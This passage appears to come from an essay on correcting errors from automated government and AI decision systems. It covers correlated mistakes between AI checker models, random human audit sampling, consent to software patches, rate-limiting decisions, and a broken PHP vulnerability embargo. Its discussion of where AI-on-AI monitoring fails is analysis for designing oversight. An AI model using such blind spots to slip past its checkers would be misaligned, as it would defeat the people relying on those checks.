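An AI system that checks another may miss its errors because it makes the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

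Suppose a system makes 10,000 errors and a first checker misses 10 percent of them, leaving 1,000. If a second checker also misses 10 percent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only 100 errors remain. If their mistakes overlap and the second checker misses half of the 1,000, 500 remain. Using a model from another company as the second checker may not be enough to get down to 100. A checker that uses different evidence, such as payslips instead of annual tax records, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

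People can also review a random sample of the decisions that the checkers passed. If 1 percent of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so the same few reviewers can monitor an agency that makes 50 times as many. The method often misses rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including an error. The method also works only if reviewers recognize the errors they see.

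### Consent to a repair or a ruling

A repair may need the consent of people who can't be hurried. The PHP Foundation could publish a patch but couldn't install it on other people's servers. Server owners can consent in advance by turning on automatic updates or by paying a hosting company to manage their software. The hosting company DreamHost, for instance, patched PHP across its whole network. But with advance consent, a faulty or malicious update spreads as fast as a good one.

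People harmed by one automated decision may also not accept another as the remedy. An agency could therefore let AI grant appeals but leave every rejection to staff. If AI granted 400 of 1,000 appeals immediately, staff would have to decide only the other 600. The agency would pay some claims that it should have refused, so this approach suits small claims better than large ones.

When only a slow human hearing can correct a mistake, it helps to pause the decision's effect by default until the hearing ends. After the ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Congress let many recipients of disability benefits keep their payments during an appeal if they ask promptly. Those who lose may have to pay the money back. The appeal takes as long as before, but people whose benefits should continue still have an income while they wait.

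### When slowing the action works better

An agency can also limit how fast it acts while it is still learning whether a system works. In the example, suppose that for the first 90 days it kept to the old pace, which meant 200 wrong decisions a day. If it found and stopped the fault in that time, it would have made at most 18,000 wrong decisions. At full speed, it would have to find and stop the fault within 1.8 days to do as well. The limit also delays correct decisions, so it makes more sense for decisions that take something away from people, such as debts and evictions, than for decisions that pay them.

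Slowing down is better when the harm is irreversible or when repair depends on thousands of separate owners. It's also better when the harm takes years to show, since more computing power won't reveal it sooner. Speeding up the correction works better when one organization controls the system and can reverse what it did, as Google largely could.

An agency head can usually limit the agency's pace unless a statute sets deadlines for its decisions. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, so it needs a regulator or an agreement that binds them too. Replacing encryption requires even more agreement, because both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies supported a faster move to the new standards but set no common deadline.

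Attackers won't agree to slow down. Defenders can only delay them by keeping a weakness secret, which requires everyone who knows about it to cooperate and nobody else to discover it. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that other laboratories, including foreign ones, are also advancing.

The secrecy around the PHP flaws broke down when a forum user leaked details, Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack, and the software company Chainguard released the fix hours early. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified the early release, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, calls it the wrong decision. An early fix protects one company's customers but shows attackers where to look for flaws on everyone else's servers. Amazon's evidence gives Chainguard's argument some support, though Amazon couldn't tell whether the early attack attempts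 would have worked on real systems.

French government offices, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna instead took their websites offline until they could install the patch. Visitors lost access for a while, but the owners could protect their servers without a finished patch or anyone else's agreement.
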